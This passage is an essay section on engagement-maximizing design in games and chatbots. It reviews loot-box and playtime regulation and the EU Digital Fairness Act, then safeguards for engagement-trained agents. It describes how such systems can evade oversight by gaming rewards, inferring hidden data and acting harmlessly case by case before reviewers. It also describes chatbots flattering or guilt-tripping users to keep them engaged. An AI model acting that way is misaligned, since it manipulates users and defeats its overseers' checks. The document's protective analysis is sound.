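Ilkka Paananen, who runs the mobile games company Supercell, defends free-to-play games. He says that about 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and that making it harder for the rest to pay means "fewer free games for everyone", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). Free games are a real benefit, especially for people who could not afford a full-price game.

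A business like this depends on the 5% of players who pay. Enthusiasts pay more than casual fans in many hobbies, so this isn't wrong in itself, but the figure doesn't show whether those players are glad they paid. Defenders have some experimental support. Ascarza and colleagues found that easier boards raised spending, so a free game doesn't have to frustrate people to make money.

Celia Hodent, a psychologist who was director of user experience at Epic Games, called in 2019 for the industry to write a code of ethics. She rejects the idea that games in general are addictive and asks developers to give up particular practices, above all with children. She distinguishes between encouraging people to play and punishing them for stopping, for example by taking away a reward when they miss a day.

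One weakness of a voluntary code is that a studio may lose money to a rival if it gives up a profitable practice and the rival doesn't. Hodent's distinction is also harder to apply than it seems, because a designer can sometimes turn a punishment into an encouragement by changing only the wording.

### Rest bonuses, reminders and limits

In an early version of *World of Warcraft*, before its release, players earned experience points at half the normal rate after hours of continuous play, and they hated it. According to Rob Pardo, the game's lead designer at the time, Blizzard then presented the full rate as a bonus for rested players and the half rate as normal.

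Suppose a level takes 1,000 points, and each monster is worth 10 points to a rested player and 5 to a tired one. The player has to defeat 100 monsters when rested or 200 when tired. If the designer doubles all the point values, the level takes 2,000 points and each monster is worth 20 or 10, so the counts stay the same. Players accepted the second version because it felt like a bonus.

In the original game, a character resting at an inn earned a bonus worth 5% of a level every eight hours, up to a maximum of one and a half levels after ten days. The bonus gave players a reason to stop for the night and another to return within ten days, so an AI system rewarded for return visits might well choose it too. Blizzard has not published a test of whether the bonus shortened players' sessions.

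The best evidence on break reminders comes from gambling. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 slot games in a row. When the message compared players with other people and corrected common mistaken beliefs, about twice as many stopped as with a plain message, but that was still only about 1%. People who play 1,000 games without a break are unusually hard to persuade, so a reminder might work better on an ordinary player after an hour.

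Players who set their own spending limits can choose ones so high that they never reach them. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling*, randomly prompted some new customers of a gambling site to set a limit. The prompted customers were more likely to set one, but as a group they lost about as much as customers who saw no prompt. Until 2019, South Korea instead capped adults' spending on an online PC game at 500,000 won a month. A fixed cap applies even to people who would never set their own, but it also stops wealthy enthusiasts from buying what they want.

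### What happened to published odds and labels

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar, has downloaded popular games to check whether companies follow the rules on loot boxes. The table gives results from several of Xiao's studies, most of which covered the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in one country.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| China: the law requires companies to publish odds | 95.6% of games with loot boxes did so |
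| Britain: Apple requires companies to publish odds | 64% of games with loot boxes did so |
| Belgium: the regulator treats paid loot boxes as illegal gambling | 82 of the 100 games still sold random rewards |
| Google Play: games with loot boxes must carry a label | 71% of popular games with loot boxes had none |

The Chinese figure comes from *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021). It makes the law look more successful than it was, because only 5.5% of the games with loot boxes displayed the odds automatically on the purchase screen. The law let companies choose where to publish the odds, and most put them where players were unlikely to look, such as behind small buttons or on websites.

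Most players who see the odds don't spend less as a result. In *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (2022), Xiao, Fraser and Newall surveyed Chinese players. Of those who bought loot boxes, 84.6% had seen published odds, and 19.3% of that group said they spent less because of them. So about one in six of all buyers cut their spending, by their own account.

Comparing China with Britain suggests that companies obey a law more readily than a platform's rule, but Belgium's ban on random rewards shows that a law alone is not enough. *Breaking Ban* (Xiao, 2023) found random rewards on sale about as widely in Belgium as in Britain, where they were legal. Some large publishers had withdrawn them from Belgium in 2018 and 2019, but the regulator had done little about the thousands of mobile games, and companies that obeyed the ban lost revenue to those that didn't.

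In 2022 the British government decided not to legislate on loot boxes, giving the industry a chance to regulate itself. In 2023 the trade body Ukie published 11 principles that companies were to follow by July 2024. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (2025) checked the leading iPhone games after the deadline and found that the principles were not being enforced. Fewer than a quarter of the games with loot boxes disclosed them before download, and fewer than a tenth published the odds in the way the principles required.

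One weakness of game ratings is that the boards rely partly on what companies tell them. A developer who submits a game to Google Play fills in a questionnaire, and software generates the rating from the answers. Xiao's *Beneath the label* (2023) compared the loot-box labels of the American and European rating boards. Of the games that at least one board had labelled, 60.6% had no such label from the other, so whether parents saw a warning depended on where they lived.

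PEGI, the European board, has since tightened its rule. Games that sell random items have been rated 16 or higher since June 2026, which moved *EA Sports FC* up from PEGI 3, according to Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*. Parents can easily understand a change from 3 to 16, and it gives publishers a commercial reason to remove the random items. Six months is too short to show whether publishers will do so, or whether fewer children will play.

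A few companies have voluntarily removed paid random rewards. In December 2019, Psyonix replaced the random crates in *Rocket League* with items at fixed prices. Players could now see what each item cost, and when they complained that the prices were too high, Psyonix cut them within days. This doesn't show that problem gamblers spent less. The best evidence on that is still the study of *Heroes of the Storm*, in which problem gamblers spent less after loot boxes were removed.

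### Limits on playing time

China has the strictest playing-time rules. From November 2019, it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on an ordinary day and three hours on a public holiday. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined 7 billion hours of play from before and after the change. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. After the rules took effect, accounts were 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week.

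The data did not include players' ages, so the study could have missed a fall in heavy play among children. If a fifth of heavy players were under 18 and the rules made half of them cut back, heavy play would fall by only 10% overall, and a rise among adults could easily hide it. Zendle and colleagues had also decided in advance to ignore any change smaller than a doubling or halving. The study is therefore good evidence against a large fall in heavy play across the population, but weak evidence about how the rules affected children.

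In 2021, China cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of playing time in its Chinese games fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. Tencent can only count accounts it knows belong to minors, so these figures leave out children who play on a grandparent's account.

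From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from playing online PC games between midnight and 6 a.m. Lee, Kim and Hong found that the rule lengthened their sleep by about a minute and a half a night. Children could use a parent's identity or switch to a phone, and many would have been asleep anyway. The country later abolished the rule.

### Enforcement against single companies

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, obtained a $520 million settlement from Epic Games in December 2022, made up of a $275 million penalty over children's privacy in *Fortnite* and $245 million for refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons let people buy items by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their banks. By June 2025, the FTC had sent players nearly $200 million.

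In January 2025, Cognosphere, the publisher of *Genshin Impact*, agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misled players about their chances of winning rare prizes and hidden the real cost behind several layers of virtual currency. The settlement bars the company from selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent and requires it to disclose odds and exchange rates. Cognosphere disputed many of the allegations.

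Both cases took years and ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the designs. But compliance is easy to check when an order names a company and a practice, and the refunds reached people who had lost money. Neither case dealt with what a company trains its software to maximize.

In September 2026, European authorities also began coordinated action over the sale of in-game currencies by companies including King and Supercell, according to Mobilegamer.biz.

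### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and member governments can still change it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, so they could not bind anyone before December 2027 even if lawmakers approved them at once. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the largest cases.

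Three articles deal directly with what games sell.

| Practice | Players under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes (Article 15) | Not allowed | Allowed, with published odds and a way to switch them off |
| Paid virtual currency (Article 14) | Off unless a parent approves | Allowed |
| Pay-to-win and pay-to-progress (Article 16) | Not allowed | Allowed |

Companies would also have to show the real-money value of items priced in a paid virtual currency, whatever the player's age. Petrov explains that they would have to leave bulk bonuses and promotions out of the calculation. If 1,000 coins cost €10 and a bundle of 5,000 costs €40, a 1,000-coin hat would show a price of €10, not €8. Paananen objects that any euro figure is a guess, because players buy coins at different prices. The figure would be too high for people who bought the bundle, but it would still give them a much better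 idea of the cost than a number of coins does.

The rules for minors apply if a game is directed at them, or if the company is "aware with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. That wording comes from a leaked draft described in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), and the published text largely matches that draft. Companies could use a game's age rating as evidence of its audience. Under the draft, minors count as a significant part of the audience once they make up 25% of it.

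Two broader articles matter more for software that learns. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", and an annex lists ten practices that are always unfair, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse someone's decision. The countdown that restarts whenever it runs out would probably break Article 10's general ban. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, and would mainly require companies to provide an off switch. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it names autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions.

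### Whether the act covers AI systems

*欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网, says the leaked draft of the act would let users switch off AI features that simulate a personal relationship to keep them interacting. A game character that pleads with players not to leave could fall under this rule.

Two details of the act's wording extend its reach. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the off switch as applying to features "designed, or reasonably foreseen," to encourage compulsive use. A studio could therefore be responsible for behaviour that its software learned without anyone planning it, at least once an audit had revealed it. The act also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), so a chatbot that manipulated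 someone into staying for another ten minutes might break the law without selling anything.

It is less clear how the act would apply to hidden systems. Players can't switch off a matchmaker that arranges a loss, and a court would have to decide whether choosing an opponent counts as operating a manipulative interface. A studio could also follow all the articles described here and still train its software to maximize minutes played.

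The act would also recognize that circumstances, not just age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues welcome this, but the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how a person responds to pressure. Software that reaches players at the end of a bad day might exploit a weakness that isn't grave enough to meet that test.

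The Commission separately proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would require AI companions open to minors, as well as general chatbots, to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only over time. A four-week trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues might be one way, although few companies would want to wait a month before each release.

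### Objections to the act

Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, the two main trade bodies, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". They argue that it "would undermine the protections that already work", such as PEGI ratings and parental controls, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). On loot boxes, Xiao's results are strong evidence against this argument, since most companies ignored the industry's promises and many games lacked the required labels. Parental controls may work better, but Xiao's studies did not test them.

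The objection about age ratings is stronger. The trade bodies say that the act would treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as aimed at children, although a rating describes what is suitable for a child, not who plays. The leaked draft is milder because it treats the rating only as evidence that a game is aimed at children, but a cautious publisher may not want to argue that distinction in court. Petrov points out that a game with paid packs now gets at least a PEGI 16, and that a rating of 16 could bar its publisher from selling them. The publisher would then need an 18 rating to keep selling packs to adults, which would make a football game, for example, off limits to 16-year-olds.

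The German trade body objects that the same bans apply to 6- and 17-year-olds, and Ukie would rather leave such decisions to parents. Both have a point about older teenagers, whom most countries allow to take some risks. But the link between loot boxes and problem gambling looked stronger among older teenagers than among adults. Developers also complain that the terms are vague. According to The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026), trade bodies fear that "pay-to-progress" could cover almost any purchase that speeds up a game. Extra moves in a puzzle game are one such purchase, and lawmakers could settle the question by listing such cases.

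The think tank ITIF (2026) objects that "addictive design" has no clinical basis, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could include books and television. The research on playing time partly supports this, because long hours alone predicted little about well-being. But it is reasonable for a law to let people switch off streaks even if no one has proved that streaks cause a disorder.

Other critics consider the act too weak. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC had asked for a ban on paid loot boxes, premium currencies and pay-to-win for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered turning attention-maximizing features off by default but decided against it, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to make the off switches as tiresome as cookie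 banners. Article 29 prohibits designs that undermine compliance, which could help if regulators enforce it, but even a convenient switch will do little for people who never look for it.

### Which rules worked

Companies were most likely to follow a rule when it required something visible and somebody could punish them for leaving it out. China's law on odds met both conditions. The Belgian ban was just as visible, but mobile companies had little reason to expect a penalty, and the British principles relied on goodwill. Enforcement therefore matters more than whether a rule is a law or self-regulation.

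Outsiders could measure compliance with all three because anyone can download a game and look for a loot box. They can't check a playing-time limit without the company's data, and they can't see a hidden change in difficulty at all.

Far fewer rules have been shown to affect players. Published odds, break reminders and self-chosen limits work only if players act on them, and most players didn't. There is better evidence for refunds and for removing loot boxes, neither of which requires players to resist anything mid-game. Based on this record, the Digital Fairness Act's bans for minors are more likely to work than its off switches for adults, provided that companies can tell who is a minor. No rule compared here limited what a company may train its software to maximize, so the results are only indirect evidence of how such a limit would work.

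## Building limits into an engagement-trained agent

A studio can also build limits into the system. Some limits hold no matter what the system learns, while others work only if a player or reviewer notices a problem. The table lists six kinds, roughly from strongest to weakest. The last column describes how a system could stay within each limit and still defeat its purpose.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | How a system could get round it |
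|---|---|---|---|
| Remove actions | Anything that needs the missing action | Good uses of the same action | Combine the remaining actions to similar effect |
| Restrict the player model | Targeting based on chosen facts, such as past spending | Help that depends on the same facts | Infer the facts from other data |
| Change the reward | Gains that the new reward doesn't count | Some engagement, and the work of measuring something better | Raise the new measure without improving what it stands for |
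| Limit optimization | Behaviour that becomes common only under heavy training | Part of the benefit of training | Make small gains that add up over many updates |
| Give players controls | Unwanted treatment of players who use them | Design work and some revenue | Put the pressure on everyone who leaves the default |
| Require human approval | Changes that reviewers recognize as harmful | Staff time and slower updates | Settle on behaviour that looks harmless case by case |

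### Removing actions and data

A studio can keep a character from raising prices for a frustrated player by not letting it set prices at all. Removing actions works well for prices, timers and message slots, because the studio can list every action available to the character. It works less well for free text, where an innkeeper who is blocked from offering discounts could still mention the sale next door three times in an evening.

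Restricting the agent's data is an even weaker limit. A studio might hide players' spending from the innkeeper but let her see their armour. If only paying players own armour, the agent could still use it to identify them.

### Taking away the credit for a habit

A studio can leave an action available and remove the reason to misuse it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. A player's habits are a good example. Under a path-specific objective, the system gets no credit for reward it gains by changing the delicate parts.

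To calculate this, designers choose a default action and work out what the player's habits would have been after it. These habits are *Z*₀, and the habits that action *a* actually produces are *Z*ₐ. Ordinary training scores the action by *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ), the total reward that follows. The path-specific objective instead uses *U*(*a*, *Z*₀), as if the action had not affected the habits.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts, and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

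In the streak example, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, pressure was worth 12.5 and the fun level 10. Take the fun level as the default, which leaves the player casual and yields 1.0 a day. Pressure still earns 0.8 today, but every later day now counts as 1.0:

0.8 + (0.9 × 1.0)/(1 − 0.9) = 9.8.

The fun level now scores 0.2 higher than pressure at any discount factor, because the two differ only in today's reward. Giving future rewards more weight no longer favours pressure.

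The other approach is to subtract a penalty when the player's habits or tastes shift. A one-time penalty above 2.5 reverses the agent's choice when γ is 0.9, but the penalty has to exceed 29.5 when γ is 0.99. If a studio lengthens the horizon without raising the penalty, the agent will pressure the player again. Subtracting 0.3 for each day the player is habitual avoids this, because it cancels the habit's extra value at any horizon.

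The two methods differ when a habit forms as a side effect. Suppose another kind of pressure earns 1.1 today and creates the same habit. The path-specific objective gives it a value of 10.1, so the system chooses it and the player still forms the habit. A single penalty of 3 lowers its value from 12.8 to 9.8, so the system rejects it. But the same penalty would also make the system reject an enjoyable tutorial that earned 1.1 today and left the player with a lasting taste for harder puzzles.

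Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. The method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, somewhat even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Gaming habits may be similar, since people can form habits around almost anything they do every day.

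The method also lets a system benefit from accidents. When the ice-cream agent acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short route. Similarly, a game that tries out streaks at random would make some players habitual and could then treat them as habitual players.

The main practical difficulty is estimating *Z*₀. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine it from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions. They can simulate a default policy they trust, write a rule for how habits usually develop, or freeze the habits at today's level. A holdout group on a fixed version of the game would help with the first two, because it shows how habits develop without the system.

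### Deciding which changes are legitimate

With either method, the studio still has to decide which changes to protect players from. A demanding tutorial can have exactly the same numbers as the streak. If the studio protects everything about the player, the agent also gets no credit for teaching.

In their news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the system build users' loyalty, because they considered loyalty earned through good service acceptable. A game studio can't use the same rule, because a streak builds loyalty too. It could instead credit the system when players return because of their skill and knowledge of the game, but not when they return because they worry about missing a day or believe a character suffers when left alone. The studio would have to measure these reasons with surveys, and the system could still bring players back for a reason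 nobody had thought to ask about.

Another approach lets people choose how they want to be influenced. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbot companies should offer an opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being, measured by outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. Users would choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them, and they could overrule the chatbot's objections. A player who chose the coach would be agreeing to some pressure. However, outcomes such as regret and progress take weeks to appear and give a system little to learn from.

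Advance consent will miss some good changes, because few beginners know that they will come to love chess endgames. A studio should still withhold the credit when in doubt. Designers can write the tutorial themselves, and withholding credit only stops the software from searching for its own ways to change the player.

### Rewarding something besides engagement

Social media companies have more publicly documented experience than game studios with adding other signals to an engagement score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with 18 people from industry and academia and on published and leaked company results. The table lists some of the trade-offs.

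| Change to the ranking | Early result | Later or other result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group | Activity up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and grown by three months |
| Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed | Time spent down 20% and 10% over three months | Share of posts from untrustworthy sources up 70% and 20% |

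The first two results suggest that a company that favors quality can eventually recover what it loses at first. In the third, the companies dropped engagement ranking along with the quality measures built into it, and both engagement and quality fell. Companies choose what to publish, and leaks are not a random sample either, so failures may be missing from this record.

Surveys are another source of reward. Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Few people answer any one survey, so companies train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. A system strongly optimized to raise such a prediction will do so mostly by exploiting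 its errors.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that companies set objectives at four levels: the ranking formula, the test used to decide whether to launch a change, a team's goals for the next 6 to 12 months, and the company's headline numbers. Taking retention out of the formula therefore achieves little if a studio still uses retention to choose which version to launch.

The largest independent test is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension showed 9,386 volunteers on Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of rival parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose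 by 0.32 on X, so ranking posts for other aims doesn't always reduce engagement.

The alternatives also made people's reported experience of social media worse by 0.038 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. Two of the five, which added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, accounted for most of the decline. These effects are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Still, they warn game designers that a new target can improve while something left out of the reward gets worse.

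### Limiting optimization

A simple way to limit optimization is to let the system choose among only a few drafts of each reply, as Chai's chatbot did with four. If the original model writes a guilt-inducing reply 1% of the time, players see one at most 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of the time with four drafts, even if the reward model always prefers it. With 100 drafts, they could see one up to 63% of the time. Using fewer drafts also makes the system less likely to find an unusually good reply.

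Retraining can push the rate past this cap. If the studio trains the next version to imitate the selected replies, the new model starts at 3.9%, and picking from four drafts raises the rate to 15%. Another round of retraining and selection raises it to 47%. Each update looks like a modest change from the previous version, so the studio should compare every version with the original.

### Player controls and human approval

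Most players will never use the controls. The platforms in the workshop reported that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users adjusted their feeds. At Meta, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. The default therefore matters more than the option to change it. Controls can also mislead the studio. If everyone who dislikes streaks turns them off, the remaining players will respond well to streaks, and the studio may conclude from their average response that players in general like them.

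Human approval works best on short lists, such as twenty farewells or a dozen quests. A reviewer who reads a chatbot's replies one at a time can't see that it sends its bad replies mainly to lonely players. A company can also overrule its reviewers' doubts, as OpenAI did with the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

### What AI developers say they optimize for

A studio that builds a character on another company's language model also inherits that company's training. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says its Claude models should avoid flattery and should not encourage "excessive engagement or reliance" that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds value to their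 lives, not because they feel compelled.

Studios can give Claude a persona and change its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, but Anthropic says studios cannot override some protections for users. These limits matter for a character scripted to be clingy.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it takes as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. People may also return out of habit or attachment, as with games. OpenAI expects satisfied users to keep subscribing, so it also has a financial interest in whether people return.

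These are stated aims, and neither document shows how the models behave. The EUDAIMONIA results are only a partial check, because one of the benchmark's nine rules concerned prolonging conversations. Anthropic has also reported how Claude performs on tests of flattery and of conversations about suicide, which are related to the aim but don't measure it directly. OpenAI added break reminders to long sessions in August 2025. Anyone can confirm that the reminders appear, but the gambling evidence gives little reason to expect many people to act on them.

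### The law on companion chatbots

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors.

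According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), two of the laws ban specific tactics for keeping minors engaged. From January 2027, companies in Oregon must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from giving minors unpredictable rewards to maximize engagement or responding to a goodbye with simulated loneliness. Washington bans more tactics, including excessive praise, discouraging breaks and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Several of the farewells De Freitas and colleagues recorded would probably break both laws if the user were a minor.

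Colorado's law comes closer to addressing training, since it requires reasonable measures against "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" when the user is a minor. Under draft rules from August 2026, the state would consider how well a company had tested and monitored its chatbot. Connecticut goes further and bars companies from offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, so a chatbot that behaves well on average may still violate the law.

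California's first law, in force since January 2026, relied mainly on disclosures, crisis procedures and break reminders. Late amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A second law, signed in September 2026, requires outside audits. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that from July 2027 companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Companies that admit children must also assess risks before each major release and switch off long-term conversational memory by default. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that in October New York enacted a ban on 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, effective January 2027.

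Many game characters fall outside these laws. California, Oregon and Washington exempt a video game's chatbot if it discusses only the game and can't talk about subjects such as mental health or sex. A character that asks about a player's day could lose the exemption. But the exemption restricts only the topics a character can discuss, so an exempt character could still pressure a child to keep playing by saying that the village will burn if they leave.

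### A specification for one character

Mira is a hypothetical innkeeper in an online fantasy game for adults. She gives hints and suggests quests, and a language model writes her lines. The numbers are starting points that a studio would adjust.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Answer questions about the game, give a hint, suggest a quest from a list that staff approved, save progress |
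| Removed actions | Mention prices or sales, set deadlines, message players outside the game, comment on their absence |
| Goodbyes | The game saves progress and shows one of 20 farewells written by staff |
| Distress | The game stops Mira's dialogue and shows sources of help |
| Data | The current quest, recent attempts and the player's settings, but no spending history or memory of past chats |
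| Reward | Whether the player solves the problem, and whether they valued the conversation; nothing for messages, minutes, returns or purchases |
| Limit on optimization | Choose from four drafts by the original model, and never retrain that model on the winners |
| Player controls | Hints appear only on request, and players can replace Mira with a plain menu |
| Human approval | Someone outside the revenue team approves each release, and approval lapses after six months |
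| Holdout | 10% of players get a Mira whose lines staff wrote in full |

The reward is *solved* + 2 × *valued*. *Solved* is 1 if the player completes the step within three more attempts. To measure *valued*, the studio asks a random sample of players the next day, including those who haven't returned, whether talking to Mira was not, somewhat or very worthwhile. Only "very" counts as 1. The workshop participants found that players agree too easily with a plain "worth your time". A model trained on the answers scores Mira's drafts, and staff check its predictions against new answers every month.

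Suppose a full solution gets 95% of players past a puzzle, and 30% find the conversation very worthwhile. A gentle clue gets 70% past the puzzle, and 50% find the conversation very worthwhile. If the worthwhile rating counts double, the clue scores 1.7 and the solution 1.55, so Mira gives the clue. With equal weights, the solution would win by 1.25 to 1.2. The weight determines whether Mira helps players think or just gives them the solution, so staff should choose it deliberately.

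The studio replaces Mira with the staff-written version if any of these things happens:

- The share of "very worthwhile" answers falls 10 percentage points below the holdout group's, either overall or among new players, heavy spenders or late-night players. Detecting a fall of that size reliably takes about 400 answers from each side in each group.
- Mira mentions a price or pleads with a player to stay, even once.
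- She misses any of 1,000 test goodbyes before a release. Passing all 1,000 suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 failures in a million goodbyes.
- Players return more often while their answers get worse.

Mira could still raise her score by flattering people, since flattery improves ratings. Staff should therefore compare her praise with the holdout version's and test whether players who sound lonely get more of it. The studio should also expect her to keep fewer players than a character trained on return visits would. Comparing her with the staff-written Mira in the holdout group would measure only part of that difference, because that version isn't trained on return visits either. To measure all of it, the studio would have to build a character trained on return visits, which the limits are meant to prevent.
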